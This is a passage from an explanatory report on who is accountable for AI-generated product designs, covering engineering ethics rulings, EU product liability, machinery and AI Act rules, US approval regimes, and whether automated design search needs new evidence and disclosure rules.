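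The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers bars members from signing plans not prepared under their direction and control. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI to help write a report and prepare design documents, then reviewed the design documents only superficially. The board found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge, though it did not object to AI tools themselves. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy statement the same year that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace an engineer's judgement.

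Neither position requires the engineer to choose every dimension. An engineer who approved the loads, limits and models, understood how the software searched, and independently checked the final design can credibly claim to have controlled the work. An engineer who signs 100 generated designs in an eight-hour day, with less than five minutes for each, would struggle to claim the same.

Many product designers have no such duty. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, at least for their employer's own products. In an EASA-approved design organisation, compliance verification engineers do a similar job by checking that the evidence meets the requirements. For an ordinary machine in the EU, the signature on the declaration of conformity commits the manufacturer, but the person who signs may never have seen the simulation.

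### Liability under three European laws

Three recent EU laws deal with software or AI in products. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | AI built into a product | AI used to design a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Covered, because software counts as a product | The maker of a defective part is liable however it was designed |
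| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment for some self-learning safety functions | No separate rule |
| AI Act (2024/1689) | In force since August 2024, with obligations starting in stages | Stricter rules for some safety components | Not high-risk merely because it designs a product |

The Product Liability Directive has the most direct effect on a design loop. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a generated bracket breaks and injures someone, the manufacturer can't escape liability by blaming the AI agent.

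The directive also treats a digital manufacturing file as a product. Its recitals give the example of a defective, commercially supplied CAD file used to print an object that causes harm. A company that sells printable designs can therefore be liable for them even if it never makes a part.

The design software supplier's liability is less clear. The software is a product under the directive, so an injured person could in principle argue that a defect in it caused their injury. But the manufacturer's engineers chose the inputs and approved the result, so a court would have to decide whether the software was defective or the engineers misused it. Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so a manufacturer that has to scrap 500 bad brackets must rely on its contract with the supplier.

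Good records matter more under the new directive. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard to argue if the defect came from a simulator exploit that a check with a second solver would have revealed within hours.

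Outside approval can limit liability but doesn't generally remove it. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks many claims under state law. It had decided in 1996 that 510(k) clearance doesn't give the same protection.

The AI Act's stricter rules for products apply to AI that works as a safety component, such as a system that stops a machine when a person comes too close. An AI agent that designed a bracket for the machine is not a component of it. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A company that builds AI into its products should check the current text, but the date makes little difference to a company that only uses AI for design. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models have separate duties under the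 Act, but these don't include checking parts designed with the models.

### Products that no outside body sees

Most EU machinery goes on sale without outside review, as do most furniture, hand tools and bicycles. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and most consumer products for adults need no government approval before sale. Low-risk changes to regulated products can also go without outside review, such as a change to a medical device that the manufacturer judges too small to require a new 510(k) submission.

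The FAA licenses commercial launches to protect the public, but it does not certify the design of rocket engines as it does for airliner engines. A company like LEAP 71 can therefore design, print and test-fire an engine without a type certificate, although the test site and any launch have their own safety rules.

When a product can be sold without outside review of its design, authorities can still inspect it after sale and order a recall, and courts can award damages, but these steps usually come too late to prevent the first injury. Manufacturers of such products have the greatest need for their own independent reviewer, because no one else will check the design before a customer uses it.

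### Whether AI-made designs need their own rules

The case that existing product rules are enough for generated designs is strong. A test or a sound calculation can show that a bracket is too weak for its load, regardless of who or what designed it. Regulators also already look more closely at many of the features that make generated designs risky. EASA applies more scrutiny to new manufacturing methods and to simulation that replaces tests, and the FDA asks for more evidence when a decision depends heavily on a model.

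A special rule would also need a workable definition of an AI-made design, which is hard to write because people and software both shape designs. Engineers have used topology optimisation for decades. GPT-6 Astra's stent kept the five rings of the original, and people defined the dimensions that the agent adjusted. A rule covering any design that AI had influenced would soon apply to nearly everything. If the rule covered only designs without human input, companies could avoid it by having someone make a minor change, such as altering one radius.

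The main arguments for new rules concern the number of designs and how optimisers select them. Approval systems developed when each new variant took weeks of human work, which limited how many a company could submit. Automated design loops remove that limit, but certifiers still have the same number of experts. An optimiser also favours designs that exploit errors in the simulation, so a level of model error that was tolerable for a few hand-drawn designs may be unsafe for the best of 10,000. None of the approval regimes described above clearly requires a manufacturer to report how many designs it searched.

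These problems come from automated search, and a conventional optimiser can cause them as easily as a language model, so it makes more sense to change the rules on evidence than to regulate AI-made designs as a class. Santandrea and colleagues argue similarly, without singling out AI, that regulators should say how far simulation can count in certification and routinely require manufacturers to report the uncertainty in their models. If companies also had to disclose the size of the search and the result of an independent check, they could do so in the reports that certifiers already receive, with little extra work if they had done the checks.

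Disclosure would help less with products that no outside body reviews. For these, regulators could require the same information in the manufacturer's technical file, where inspectors and courts could find it after an accident. Requiring outside approval for every software-optimised machine part would catch more faults before sale, but it would also send many low-risk parts to assessors who are already short of time. It would be better to base the requirement on the harm a failure could cause. If a part can kill someone when it breaks, the case for an independent check before sale is strong, whether an engineer or an AI agent designed it.
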